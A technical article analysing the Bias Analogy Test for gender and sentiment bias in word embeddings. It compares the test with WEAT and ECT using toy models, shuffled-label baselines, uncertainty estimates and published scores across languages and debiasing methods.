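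The other choice is whether to scale the vectors to unit length first, which can change any score. Lauscher and colleagues mention unit-length vectors only when describing one of their debiasing methods, not when describing BAT. According to the README of their code, the test is a function in the file *evaluation/eval.py*, and a linked notebook reproduces their BAT scores for English fastText vectors. Anyone writing a new version can test it on the same vectors, with and without scaling, and see which setting gives the same scores.

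### What one comparison measures

The squared distance from a query q to a word x is

‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q · x + ‖x‖².

The first term is the same for every candidate. If all word vectors have length 1, the last term is too, so the nearest word is the one with the largest inner product with q. (Ranking by cosine would then give the same order.) For q1, the expected answer a1 therefore beats a rival r exactly when q1 · a1 > q1 · r. Substituting t1 − t2 + a2 for q1 and rearranging gives

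(a1 − r) · (t1 − t2) > r · a2 − a1 · a2.

The left side is an association contrast, which measures how much more strongly a1 is associated with t1 than with t2, compared with the same difference for r. The right side is a threshold that the contrast has to exceed. It contains no target words and measures how much closer the rival is to the query's attribute word than the expected answer is.

Some invented cosines for physics − poetry + sister show how much the threshold matters:

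| Word | With *physics* | With *poetry* | With *sister* |
|---|---|---|---|
| brother | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| his | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| mother | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

For *brother* against *mother*, the contrast is (0.10 − 0.15) − (0.05 − 0.18) = 0.08. This is above the threshold of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, so *brother* ranks higher. It would rank higher even if *physics* and *poetry* were swapped, because the contrast would then be −0.08, still above the threshold. For *his* against *mother*, the contrast is also 0.08, but the threshold is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so *his* ranks lower. The association with science is the same in both comparisons, but the results differ because *his* is a pronoun and *mother*, like *sister*, is a family word.

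The condition for q2 has the same form. The expected answer a2 beats a rival r from A1 exactly when

(r − a2) · (t1 − t2) > r · a1 − a2 · a1.

Fournier and colleagues had split the ordinary analogy score into similarity and offset terms in much the same way. BAT compares two candidates, so only the difference between their similarities to the query's attribute word matters. That difference can still be much larger than the contrast.

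If the vectors have different lengths, the last term of the squared distance no longer cancels, and the condition for q1 becomes

(a1 − r) · (t1 − t2) > r · a2 − a1 · a2 + (‖a1‖² − ‖r‖²) / 2.

Suppose that a2 and r have length 2, a1 has length 3, and both candidates, a1 and r, have a cosine of 0.5 with a2. If the targets made no difference, the candidates would tie when all vectors were scaled to unit length. At their original lengths, the squared distance from a2 is 7 for a1 and 4 for r, so r wins only because its vector is shorter. Vector length varies with factors such as word frequency, so it is better to scale the vectors to unit length first.

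Vectors scaled to unit length before debiasing should be scaled again afterward, because debiasing can change their lengths. Subtracting a component from a unit vector shortens it. Another of Lauscher and colleagues' debiasing methods averages each vector with a rotated copy of itself, which also shortens it unless the two are identical. Without rescaling, part of the difference between the scores before and after debiasing may come from the vectors' lengths.

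### How BAT relates to WEAT

WEAT uses the same four lists but forms no analogies. It first computes an association for each target word t:

s(t) = mean of cos(t, a1) over A1 − mean of cos(t, a2) over A2.

For *physics* in test 8, this is its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words. The test statistic is the sum of s(t) over T1 minus the sum over T2. What most papers report is the effect size,

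d = [mean of s(t) over T1 − mean of s(t) over T2] / (standard deviation of s(t) over all target words).

WEAT uses a permutation test to judge significance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way (or in many random ways), and recalculates the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger value than the original lists.

Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page in the documentation of a software library, rewrites the WEAT statistic for unit vectors. With N words in each attribute list, it equals

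(1/N) (sum of T1 − sum of T2) · (sum of A1 − sum of A2).

WEAT measures how far a target direction, such as art to science, agrees with an attribute direction, such as female to male. The 2016 measure called direct bias is simpler and uses one direction instead of two. *The SAME score* (2022) defines it as the average of |cos(w, g)|^c over a set of words w, where g is the gender direction and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Because direct bias uses absolute values, it does not show whether the science words lean male and the art words female or the other way round.

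BAT's left side has the same two directions as WEAT. Averaging the contrast (a1 − r) · (t1 − t2) over all of BAT's comparisons gives exactly the numerator of WEAT's effect size, provided the vectors have unit length. The average of the threshold is

average cosine between two words from the same attribute list − average cosine between two words from opposite lists.

The clustering term is usually positive, since attribute words on the same list tend to resemble each other. WEAT counts any positive numerator as evidence of the stereotype. For each comparison, BAT also requires the association to outweigh this clustering, and it records only whether that happened, not by how much.

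Two embeddings with the same WEAT numerator can therefore have quite different BAT scores. If male and female words form tight, well-separated clusters in one, its threshold is high and its BAT score is low. So an embedding that represents gender more distinctly can look less biased on BAT.

### A toy model

A toy model, invented here for illustration, shows how the score responds to a known amount of bias. It has eight matched pairs of attribute words, like *brother* and *sister*, all with unit-length vectors. Each vector has three parts:

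- a gender component, which is γ for the male words and −γ for the female ones;
- a component π that a word shares only with its own partner (π is just a label here, not the number);
- a remainder that is the same for all sixteen words.

Every science word has a gender component of β, and every art word has one of −β. No other difference between the two groups affects the attribute words.

The contrast is then 4βγ in every comparison, because the expected answer and the rival differ by 2γ along the gender direction and the two targets differ by 2β. The threshold depends on whether a1 and a2 are partners. If they are not, the rival has the advantage of sharing a2's gender, and the threshold is 2γ². If they are, the expected answer also benefits from the shared component, and the threshold falls to 2γ² − π². So the expected answer wins

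- unmatched comparisons, such as *father* against *mother* for a query containing *sister*, only if β > γ/2;
- matched comparisons, such as *brother* against *mother* for the same query, only if 4βγ > 2γ² − π².

With eight pairs, a1 and a2 are partners in one eighth of the comparisons.

Let γ = 0.4 and π² = 0.5. Two partners then have a cosine of 0.68, two words of the same gender 0.50, and two unmatched words of different genders 0.18. The expected answer wins the matched comparisons whenever β is above −0.11 and the unmatched ones only when β is above 0.2:

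| β | WEAT numerator | Matched comparisons won | Unmatched comparisons won | BAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −0.24 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BAT gives the same score to an unbiased embedding and to one in which every science word leans male and every art word leans female. The score then jumps to its maximum within a small range of β.

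WEAT's effect size does no better at measuring the amount of bias in this model. All science words have the same association and all art words have its opposite, so the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the numerator as β decreases. The effect size is therefore 2, its maximum, for any positive β, even 0.001. It measures how cleanly the two groups separate, while the distance between them is measured only by the numerator.

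Real words are less uniform, which smooths out the jump. If each comparison has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores become 15% for β = 0, 30% for β = 0.1 and 70% for β = 0.25. BAT can then detect the smaller bias, though an embedding with a clear stereotype still scores far below 50%.

It's not obvious which values of β are realistic for science and art words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the gender component of occupation words had an average size of 0.08. If β is close to that for science and art words, most unmatched comparisons fall well below γ/2, and the score depends largely on how the attribute words cluster.

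### Why 50% is not the score of an unbiased embedding

Because the score is a percentage of wins, 50% seems to mean no bias, as 50% heads would for a coin. *AraWEAT* gives this rule for reading the score: "The higher the BAT score, the higher the bias." In the toy model, the rule holds when only the target words change but fails when the attribute words change too, as they do under some debiasing methods.

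Suppose a method removes the gender component from the attribute words, so that γ = 0. The contrast 4βγ is then 0 whatever the value of β. The threshold for matched comparisons is −π², so the expected answer still wins them. For unmatched comparisons, both sides are 0, so tiny leftover differences decide the result, and the expected answer wins about half the time. The score is therefore about 12.5% + 87.5%/2, or 56%. If the original embedding had β = 0.1, removing the gender component would raise the score from 12.5% to 56%.

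The 56% figure does not depend on the details of the toy model. If debiasing gives *brother* and *sister* identical vectors, and does the same for the other seven pairs, the unmatched expected answers for a query containing *sister* have the same seven vectors as the rivals. Whenever *uncle* beats *mother*, *father* loses to *aunt*, so wins and losses balance. The exceptions are comparisons between partners, such as *father* and *mother*, which are exact ties. The pseudocode counts a tie as a loss, which would lower the score to 50% if all partners had identical vectors, but real vectors would rarely match exactly.

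Two common debiasing methods give very different BAT scores, although both reduce the WEAT numerator in the toy model to 0. Hard debiasing, which keeps the gender of words such as *brother*, makes β = 0 and gives a score of 12.5%, or 15% with the random errors. The projection method of Dev and Phillips, which makes no such exceptions, gives 56%. A reader who saw only the BAT scores would conclude that the projection method had failed. The same mechanism may help explain why Lauscher and colleagues found that debiasing sometimes raised the score.

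Replacing q1 with a2 and q2 with a1, as if the two target words were identical, and running the count again shows what the attribute words contribute on their own. The result is how often an attribute word is closer to a word on the opposite list than to one on its own list. For lists of eight words, this takes only 896 comparisons. In the toy model, the result is 12.5% for the original vectors, whatever the value of β.

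### A baseline from shuffled target labels

The calculation with identical targets leaves out the differences between real target words, and any such difference moves the query and can reverse close comparisons. A better baseline keeps the real target words but shuffles their labels, so that each list mixes science and art words. This applies WEAT's permutation test to BAT's score.

The calculation is easier than it sounds, because the score for any split is just an average over pairs of target words:

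1. Put the sixteen target words together. For each ordered pair, such as *physics* and *poetry*, compute the share of the 896 comparisons won with the first word as t1 and the second as t2. There are 240 ordered pairs.
2. Average the 64 pairs in which t1 is a science word and t2 an art word. This is the ordinary BAT score.
3. Do the same for each of the 12,870 ways of dividing the sixteen words into two labelled groups of eight. Each score is again an average of 64 of the values from the first step.
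4. The average over all the splits is the baseline. The share of splits that score at least as high as the real one is the p-value.

The baseline from the fourth step equals the plain average of the 240 pair scores, so someone who only wants the baseline can skip the splits.

The toy model, with the random errors included, shows why the baseline is needed:

| Embedding | Matched won | Unmatched won | BAT score | Baseline from shuffled labels |
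|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 82% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| β = 0.1 | 96% | 21% | 30% | 17% |
| β = 0.2 | 99% | 50% | 56% | 23% |
| β = 0.25 | 100% | 66% | 70% | 26% |
| Gender removed from attribute words | 99% | 50% | 56% | 56% |

The embedding with β = 0.2 and the one without gender have the same BAT score and win the same shares of matched and unmatched comparisons. Subtracting the baseline distinguishes them, because the correct labels raise the score by 33 points in the first and by none in the second. It also puts the five embeddings in the right order, with differences of 0, 13, 33 and 44 points for the first four and 0 for the last.

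The baseline rises with β because shuffling keeps each target word's gender lean. Some shuffled pairs still have a science word as t1 and an art word as t2, and they win more comparisons than the reversed pairs lose. The baseline is therefore the score these words would get if the division into science and art had nothing to do with gender, not the score of an embedding without any gender bias.

A high p-value does not prove that a bias is absent. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes this point about WEAT, which can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove its absence. The point applies even more to BAT because of its threshold. In the toy model without random errors, all 12,870 splits score 12.5% when β = 0.1, so the p-value is 1. By contrast, WEAT's statistic is higher for the real lists than for any other split of the same words, the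 strongest result its permutation test can give.

### How uncertain the score is

If the 57,344 comparisons in test 8 were independent, a score of 45% would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points. But replacing a science word that wins every comparison with one that loses every comparison would change the score by 12.5 points, about thirty times that margin.

A more realistic margin of error treats the words as the sample. A separate BAT score can be computed for each science word, using only the comparisons that involve it. Suppose the eight scores are 62, 55, 51, 48, 44, 40, 35 and 25 (invented figures). Their mean is the overall score, 45, and their standard deviation is 11.7. Dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 4.1 points and, with the wider multiplier used for small samples, a 95% interval of about 35 to 55. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from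 the choice of science words.

Resampling can include the art words as well. The 64 scores for pairs of a science word and an art word form an eight-by-eight table. The program draws eight rows and eight columns at random, allowing repeats, and averages the cells where they cross. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is an approximate interval. The first step of the shuffling procedure already produces the table, so the program doesn't need to compute new distances.

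Attribute words need more care. If the program draws *brother* and *sister* twice, the sample contains extra matched comparisons, which the expected answer usually wins, so the score drifts upwards. A simpler method is to leave out one pair at a time, recompute the score, and see how much the eight results differ. With n pairs and scores x₁ to xₙ, the jackknife estimate of the standard error is

√[ ((n − 1)/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ],

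where x̄ is the average of the scores. The factor in front is large because two samples that each omit one pair have most of their words in common, so their scores differ much less than the scores of two fresh samples would.

These intervals have no strict probabilistic meaning, because the eight science words are not a random sample of all science words. They show how much the score would probably vary with other words of the same kind, but they can't correct for a fault that all the words share.

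Short lists cause the same problem for other measures of bias. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) models the distances between individual words instead of reducing them to one number. It concludes that the word lists common in this research usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias, even where single-number scores suggest one. Longer lists might still reveal a bias.

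The Bayesian analysis also compared the attribute words with neutral words and with words about humans. In the flowers-and-insects test, the supposedly associated words were only slightly closer than the neutral ones, and the words about humans were the furthest away. BAT has no such controls. A researcher could add one by running the test with neutral words, such as names of furniture and tools, in place of science and art. If furniture and tools produce as large a difference from the shuffled baseline as science and art do, the result for science and art is not very interesting.

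Training the embedding also adds uncertainty because it starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same corpus gives somewhat different vectors. *The SAME score* summarises an earlier study by Du and colleagues that divides reliability into three parts. Inter-rater consistency means that scores with similar definitions agree, internal consistency means that a score gives similar results for individual samples of the same concept, and test-retest reliability means that repeated measurements agree. Resampling words addresses only internal consistency. To address test-retest reliability, a researcher who trains an embedding can train several and report the range of BAT scores. Users of a downloaded embedding cannot do this, so their intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount.

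### Separating matched and unmatched pairs

The eight male and eight female words in test 8 form natural pairs, such as *brother–sister* and *him–her*. Of the 57,344 comparisons, 7,168 use one of these pairs as a1 and a2, and the other 50,176 use words from different pairs. The two groups have different thresholds, so a single percentage combines results from two tests of different difficulty.

The matched comparisons are often too easy. *Brother* can rank above *mother* for a query containing *sister* merely because siblings appear in similar contexts, and this happens in the toy model even when β is slightly negative. A high score on this group is weak evidence of the stereotype. The unmatched comparisons are harder, and in the toy model they account for nearly all of the difference between β = 0 and β = 0.25. Reporting the two percentages separately, each with its own shuffled baseline,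 shows which group produced a change. If debiasing moves the unmatched score towards 50% and the baseline moves with it, the likely cause is that male and female words have become hard to tell apart.

Within the unmatched group, one set of comparisons deserves a score of its own. In these 7,168 comparisons, the rival is the partner of the expected answer, as when *brother* competes with *sister* for the query physics − poetry + mother. The condition for a win is

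(brother − sister) · (physics − poetry) > sister · mother − brother · mother.

In these comparisons, the two candidates are always the same kind of word, so a family word never competes with a pronoun. The left side contrasts two words that differ mainly in gender, and the right side measures how much closer *mother* is to *sister* than to *brother*. The threshold remains, but it now reflects little besides gender, so these comparisons are easier to interpret than the rest. Lists without natural pairs, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, have no such subset, so the shuffled baseline matters more for them.

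## Published scores and how they compare with other bias measures

Lauscher and colleagues published BAT scores for three English embeddings trained on Wikipedia: fastText, GloVe and CBOW (the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours). They ran WEAT test 8, on science, art and gender, and WEAT test 1, which pairs flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The table also gives the WEAT effect size and the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) score. Higher BAT and WEAT scores and lower ECT scores indicate more bias. An asterisk marks a WEAT effect that is not statistically significant.

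| Test | Embedding | BAT | WEAT | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science/art, gender | fastText | 41.0% | 1.30 | 0.74 |
| | CBOW | 45.6% | 0.81* | −0.24 |
| | GloVe | 36.3% | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| Flowers/insects, sentiment | fastText | 56.1% | 1.67 | 0.46 |
| | CBOW | 50.2% | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| | GloVe | 40.5% | 1.38 | 0.76 |

Within each embedding, BAT and WEAT are both higher for flowers and insects than for science and art. The two measures agree much less across embeddings. For science and art, CBOW has the highest BAT score but the lowest WEAT effect size. GloVe has the lowest BAT score in both comparisons, although its WEAT effect sizes show a clear bias in both.

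### How ECT works

Dev and Phillips introduced ECT together with EQT. For ECT, they averaged the vectors of male words and the vectors of female words, ranked occupations by their similarity to each average, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. In an example from *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), *doctor* is the second-closest occupation to both averages. If every other occupation also has the same rank in both lists, the correlation is 1, which counts as no bias.

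Lauscher and colleagues apply it to the four lists of a bias specification. For test 8, they average the science vectors and the art vectors, and rank the sixteen gender words by cosine similarity to each average. The order of the gender words counts, but the size of the differences does not. Some invented cosines show what this can miss:

| | his | her | brother | sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average science word | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
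| Average art word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In both rows the order is *his*, *her*, *brother*, *sister*, so ECT is 1. But science is 0.04 closer to the male words than to the female words, while art is only 0.01 closer. If every science word had the cosines in the top row and every art word had those in the bottom row, the WEAT effect size would be 2, its maximum. Pronouns may be closer than family words to almost everything, and a gender lean changes the order only if it is larger than such differences. This could easily produce GloVe's scores of 1.28 on WEAT and 0.84 on ECT.

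Lauscher and colleagues say that CBOW is unbiased on science and art according to WEAT but "extremely biased" according to ECT, and that GloVe is biased according to WEAT but not ECT. They conclude that the measures capture different aspects of bias and that researchers need several of them. The contrast for CBOW is weaker than this suggests. Its WEAT effect size of 0.81 falls only a little short of significance, since elsewhere in their results for the same test 0.83 is insignificant and 0.95 is significant. Its ECT value is also uncertain, because the usual 95% interval for a rank correlation of −0.24 over sixteen words runs from about −0.7 to 0.3.

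### Weak bias or a low baseline?

Lauscher and colleagues were surprised by the BAT scores. They wrote that, despite the famous examples from 2016, the biases "do not reflect strongly in the analogy tests". This describes the answers correctly, since on science and art the stereotyped word ranks below the competing words more often than above them in all three embeddings. But the scores don't show that the embeddings contain little bias, because an unbiased embedding can score well below 50% when words from the same attribute list resemble each other.

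Flowers and insects are a useful check because hardly anyone doubts that people write more fondly about flowers. WEAT finds that all three embeddings associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects. If 50% meant no bias, GloVe's BAT score of 40.5% would suggest the opposite association.

The most direct evidence would be a baseline from shuffled target labels for each embedding, or at least the score with the two attribute lists swapped. Lauscher and colleagues published neither. They also did not report separate scores for the two query types or for matched and unmatched pairs. Nor did they report the WEAT numerators, which give the size of the association before WEAT standardises it. Anyone could compute most of these numbers with the public notebook for English fastText.

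Lauscher and colleagues also scored three embeddings on two tests after six kinds of debiasing, and these 36 results give some indirect evidence that 50% is the wrong reference point for BAT. In 16 of them, the WEAT effect size is between −0.2 and 0.2. The BAT scores of these 16 average 42%, and only two exceed 50%, both for CBOW on science and art. If 50% were the right reference point, the scores should fall about equally on both sides of it. But a WEAT score near zero doesn't prove that a bias is gone, and debiasing can move the baseline.

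### Three ways of debiasing

The six kinds of debiasing are three methods and three combinations of them.

- **GBDD** (Generalized Bias-Direction Debiasing) subtracts every word in one target list from every word in the other and finds the main direction among these offsets. It then removes that direction from all vectors.
- **BAM** (Bias-Alignment Model) treats the two target lists as if they were translations of each other. It finds the rotation that best maps one list onto the other, applies it to the whole embedding, and averages each vector with its rotated copy.
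- **DebiasNet** is a neural network with five hidden layers. Its training examples each contain a word from T1, a word from T2 and an attribute word. It learns to make the two target words equally similar to the attribute word, with a penalty for moving any of the three too far from its original position.

These are the results for the single methods, trained only on the words added in the expanded lists:

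| Embedding | Method | Science/art: BAT | WEAT | ECT | Flowers/insects: BAT | WEAT | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | GBDD | 33.9% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 41.7% | 0.08* | 0.96 |
| | BAM | 38.4% | 0.10* | 0.72 | 56.0% | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| | DebiasNet | 33.6% | 0.05* | 0.79 | 45.0% | 0.18* | 0.80 |
| CBOW | GBDD | 43.4% | 0.38* | 0.51 | 41.1% | −0.07* | 0.91 |
| | BAM | 51.1% | 0.14* | 0.37 | 50.7% | 0.44* | 0.82 |
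| | DebiasNet | 57.5% | 0.45* | 0.05 | 46.0% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| GloVe | GBDD | 29.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 32.7% | 0.44* | 0.92 |
| | BAM | 27.8% | 1.08 | 0.90 | 39.2% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| | DebiasNet | 30.8% | 0.83* | 0.82 | 34.8% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Debiasing, whether with one method or a combination, lowers the WEAT effect size in all 36 cases, improves ECT in 34 and lowers BAT in 29. Five of the seven increases in BAT are for CBOW. The largest are on science and art, where DebiasNet raises the score from 45.6% to 57.5%, and DebiasNet followed by GBDD raises it to 57.6%. WEAT and ECT both show less bias in these two embeddings than in the original.

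### Why the measures disagree after debiasing

In test 8 the target words are science and art words, so GBDD removes what distinguishes science from art, not what distinguishes men from women. *Brother* and *sister* lose only the part of their vectors that lies along the science–art direction. BAT's threshold, which depends on how the gender words cluster, should therefore stay nearly the same, while the association contrast between the two targets shrinks. The score after GBDD is then a rough estimate of the missing baseline, and the drop is a rough estimate of what the stereotype contributed:

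| Test | Embedding | Original BAT | After GBDD | Drop in points | Original WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science/art | fastText | 41.0% | 33.9% | 7.1 | 1.30 |
| | CBOW | 45.6% | 43.4% | 2.2 | 0.81* |
| | GloVe | 36.3% | 29.1% | 7.2 | 1.28 |
| Flowers/insects | fastText | 56.1% | 41.7% | 14.4 | 1.67 |
| | CBOW | 50.2% | 41.1% | 9.1 | 1.13 |
| | GloVe | 40.5% | 32.7% | 7.8 | 1.38 |

The original BAT scores correlate only weakly with the WEAT effect sizes (0.27), but the drops correlate strongly (0.90). CBOW looks the most biased on science and art by its original score, but the least biased by its drop, as it does on WEAT. There are only six data points, and WEAT is an imperfect measure of bias, but this is what we would expect if much of the disagreement came from different baselines.

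After GBDD, fastText still has a WEAT effect size of 0.96 on science and art, and Lauscher and colleagues conclude that the method cannot fully remove the gender bias. If they are right, 33.9% is too high a baseline, and the drop understates the bias. But the WEAT effect size can remain large even when the association itself has become small, as in the toy model.

BAM and DebiasNet can also change the relationships among the attribute words. In a two-dimensional plot of the fastText vectors, Lauscher and colleagues saw that BAM had mixed together the male and female words, which were clearly separate before. This mixing lowers the threshold, which raises the BAT score, but the words' weaker association with science and art lowers the score. The two effects partly cancel, which would explain why BAM reduced BAT by only 2.6 points while WEAT fell from 1.30 to 0.10.

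Something similar may have happened to CBOW with DebiasNet, where the lower threshold may have had the stronger effect. DebiasNet's score of 57.5% is close to the toy model's score of about 56% when the gender words lose their gender component, though this could be a coincidence. Vector length is another possible cause. DebiasNet's training objective uses only cosines, so it doesn't constrain the vectors' lengths. Unless the program rescaled the vectors, a change in their lengths would affect BAT but not WEAT. Comparing BAT scores with and without rescaling would test this explanation, and running the queries with identical targets would test the first.

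DebiasNet also damages the embedding more than GBDD does. On WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that people have rated for relatedness, fastText's agreement with the ratings falls from 73.8 to 65.1 after DebiasNet is applied for test 8, but stays at 73.8 after GBDD. Some of the change in BAT scores may reflect this general damage.

### Six more languages

Lauscher and colleagues also tested fastText embeddings of six other languages, using the translated word lists from Lauscher and Glavaš. The BAT scores appear only in the supplement, without comment:

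| Language | Science/art: BAT | WEAT | ECT | Flowers/insects: BAT | WEAT | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.2% | 0.05* | 0.34 | 59.9% | 1.36 | 0.42 |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 1.16 | 0.68 | 48.1% | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 25.9% | 0.10* | 0.93 | 57.2% | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 32.1% | 0.37* | 0.50 | 43.5% | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Croatian | 39.4% | 0.13* | 0.53 | 63.4% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Turkish | 64.5% | 1.72 | 0.40 | 47.9% | 1.21 | 0.70 |

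The Italian result for science and art is the best published evidence that BAT's no-bias baseline is well below 50%. Before any debiasing, WEAT is close to zero and ECT is close to 1, so neither indicates much bias in either direction, but BAT gives 25.9%. If 50% meant no bias, that score would indicate a strong tendency to associate science with women. GBDD leaves the score at 25.9%, as expected if there was little association to remove. DebiasNet overcorrects, giving a significant WEAT effect of −1.05 in the opposite direction, and BAT falls to 14.1%. BAT therefore responds to the direction of bias in Italian, but its baseline there is much closer to 26% than to 50%.

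German and Croatian also have WEAT scores near zero and BAT scores below 40%, but their ECT values are lower, so they are less clear-cut cases. Comparing raw scores can be misleading. Spanish has a slightly lower BAT score than German, but its WEAT effect is large and significant, while German's is practically zero.

In Turkish, BAT and WEAT both show a strong stereotype for science and art. Across English fastText and the six other languages, the two measures correlate at 0.74 on this test, but at 0.45 without Turkish. The Turkish word lists are also the least comparable with the others because Turkish has one pronoun for *he* and *she*.

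The drop in BAT score after GBDD works less well as a measure of bias here than in English. Over the twelve results in the table, it correlates with WEAT at only 0.41, compared with 0.81 for the raw BAT scores. One reason may be that the researchers mapped the vectors into the English embedding and removed the direction learned there, instead of fitting GBDD to each language. The English direction may not match the corresponding direction in the other language. In Turkish, GBDD lowers WEAT only from 1.72 to 1.41 on science and art, and BAT rises by two points. Lauscher and colleagues attribute this to a poor mapping between Turkish and English. The raw scores may do better because all six languages use fastText, and baselines may differ more between embedding methods than between languages.

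### Arabic

In *AraWEAT*, Lauscher and colleagues applied BAT to six Arabic embeddings. Two are fastText models, for Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. The other four come from AraVec, a collection of word2vec embeddings trained on Arabic Wikipedia or Twitter. Besides the two tests used in the other languages, the study includes musical instruments against weapons (with pleasant and unpleasant words) and mathematics against arts (with male and female words). Each cell gives the BAT score, followed by the WEAT effect size in brackets:

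| Embedding | Flowers/insects | Instruments/weapons | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Standard | 47% (0.85) | 43% (0.51*) | 50% (−0.15*) | 44% (0.05*) |
| fastText, Egyptian | 49% (1.17) | 51% (0.97) | 51% (0.65*) | 47% (0.09*) |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 49% (0.27*) | 43% (0.98) | 57% (0.22*) | 64% (0.13*) |
| Skip-gram, Twitter | 50% (1.21) | 41% (0.87) | 46% (0.38*) | 42% (−0.98*) |
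| CBOW, Wikipedia | 45% (0.43*) | 45% (1.21) | 57% (0.57*) | 53% (−0.38*) |
| CBOW, Twitter | 39% (1.00) | 43% (0.92) | 31% (0.41*) | 40% (−0.49*) |

*AraWEAT* reports BAT scores, but its findings discuss only WEAT and a clustering test. WEAT shows a significant preference for instruments over weapons in five of the six embeddings, and their average BAT score on that test is 44%. On the two gender tests, WEAT shows nothing significant in any embedding, yet the average BAT scores are 49% and 48%. If a higher BAT score meant more bias, as the paper states, these embeddings would associate mathematics with men more strongly than weapons with unpleasantness, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, the pleasant and unpleasant words have a lower baseline than the gender words, so scores from tests with different attribute lists are not comparable.

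Rankings of the embeddings within one test are a little more consistent. On science and arts, the BAT and WEAT rankings have a correlation of 0.77. The skip-gram Wikipedia embedding, which has the highest BAT score at 64%, also has the lowest ECT, at −0.53. On mathematics and arts, BAT still agrees moderately with ECT but hardly at all with WEAT (a rank correlation of 0.12). With only six embeddings, even the correlation of 0.77 could be due to chance.

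### Later uses

The researchers who devised BAT also seem to be the ones who have used it most since. The platform by Friedrich and colleagues lets anyone upload an embedding and compute BAT, WEAT and ECT with their own word lists, through a web page or on the command line. It includes the debiasing methods GBDD and BAM but not DebiasNet.

Three of BAT's four inventors also worked on *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings* (Walter, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021), which covers debates from 1867 to 2020. The researchers divided the debates into nine periods and trained a separate CBOW embedding on each, except the Nazi period, which had too little text. They looked for antisemitism by comparing Christian and Jewish terms, and for anti-communism by comparing conservative and communist terms. The project's code, *crosstemporal bias*, includes a script that runs BAT on these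 embeddings, but the article reports results only for WEAT, ECT and a new test based on word co-occurrence.

For antisemitism, WEAT and ECT show the same main trend, with measured bias rising from the German Empire to a peak in the Weimar Republic and lower after 1949. For anti-communism, bias measured by WEAT peaks between 1949 and 1969, while bias measured by ECT rises until 1969 to 1982, dips, and then rises again up to 2020. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are not fully consistent and recommend running several in parallel to find the trends they share.

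Even when measures agree that an association exists, it may not reflect prejudice. When measured with the attribute lists for general sentiment, the bias against Jewish terms persists in the Federal Republic. Walter and colleagues attribute this to debates about the Holocaust and Germany's responsibility for it, which put words for Jews near words for death and suffering without being antisemitic. BAT would have the same problem because it uses the same lists.

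A BAT trend over these periods would also need a new baseline for each period, because the embeddings were trained separately on different amounts of text. The word lists change as well. For anti-communism, the researchers dropped terms such as *Monarchie* after 1949 and added others such as *Sowjetunion*, so the lists may account for part of any change at that date, whichever measure is used.

More recent work mostly relies on other tests. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, examined 32 studies and traced nearly all their methods to the 2016 paper on the programmer analogy, the paper that introduced WEAT, and a 2020 paper on stereotypes in language models. But the UK's Financial Conduct Authority still used a word analogy test, alongside WEAT and direct bias, in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language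 Processing* (2025).

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors before running WEAT. Anisotropy means that the vectors crowd into a few directions, and whitening rescales the space so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening changes the cosines and can therefore change the effect sizes, so a comparison with BAT should use the same whitened vectors for both tests.

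## What a low score does and does not show about remaining bias

When an embedding gives fewer stereotyped analogy answers after hard debiasing, part of the improvement follows directly from the method, because hard debiasing removes from neutral words the same gender direction that the analogy search uses. To learn whether the vectors still encode the stereotype in another form, a researcher needs a test that doesn't rely on that direction.

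### How stereotyped words stay together

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran such tests on the hard-debiased Google News vectors and on GN-GloVe, the version of GloVe that reserves one dimension for gender. They set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*, and measured how far each remaining word leaned towards *he* or *she* before debiasing. GN-GloVe has no version from before debiasing, so for that comparison they used ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus.

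The clustering test used the 500 words that leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most female. A standard algorithm, k-means, divided the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups by distance alone. The classification test used the 5,000 most strongly gendered words. A classifier was trained to predict the original lean of 1,000 of them, then tested on the other 4,000. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both tests.

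| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

GN-GloVe does better than the hard-debiased vectors on clustering but worse on the classifier. A classifier can use patterns that do not form two compact groups, so weaker clusters do not prove that the gender information is gone.

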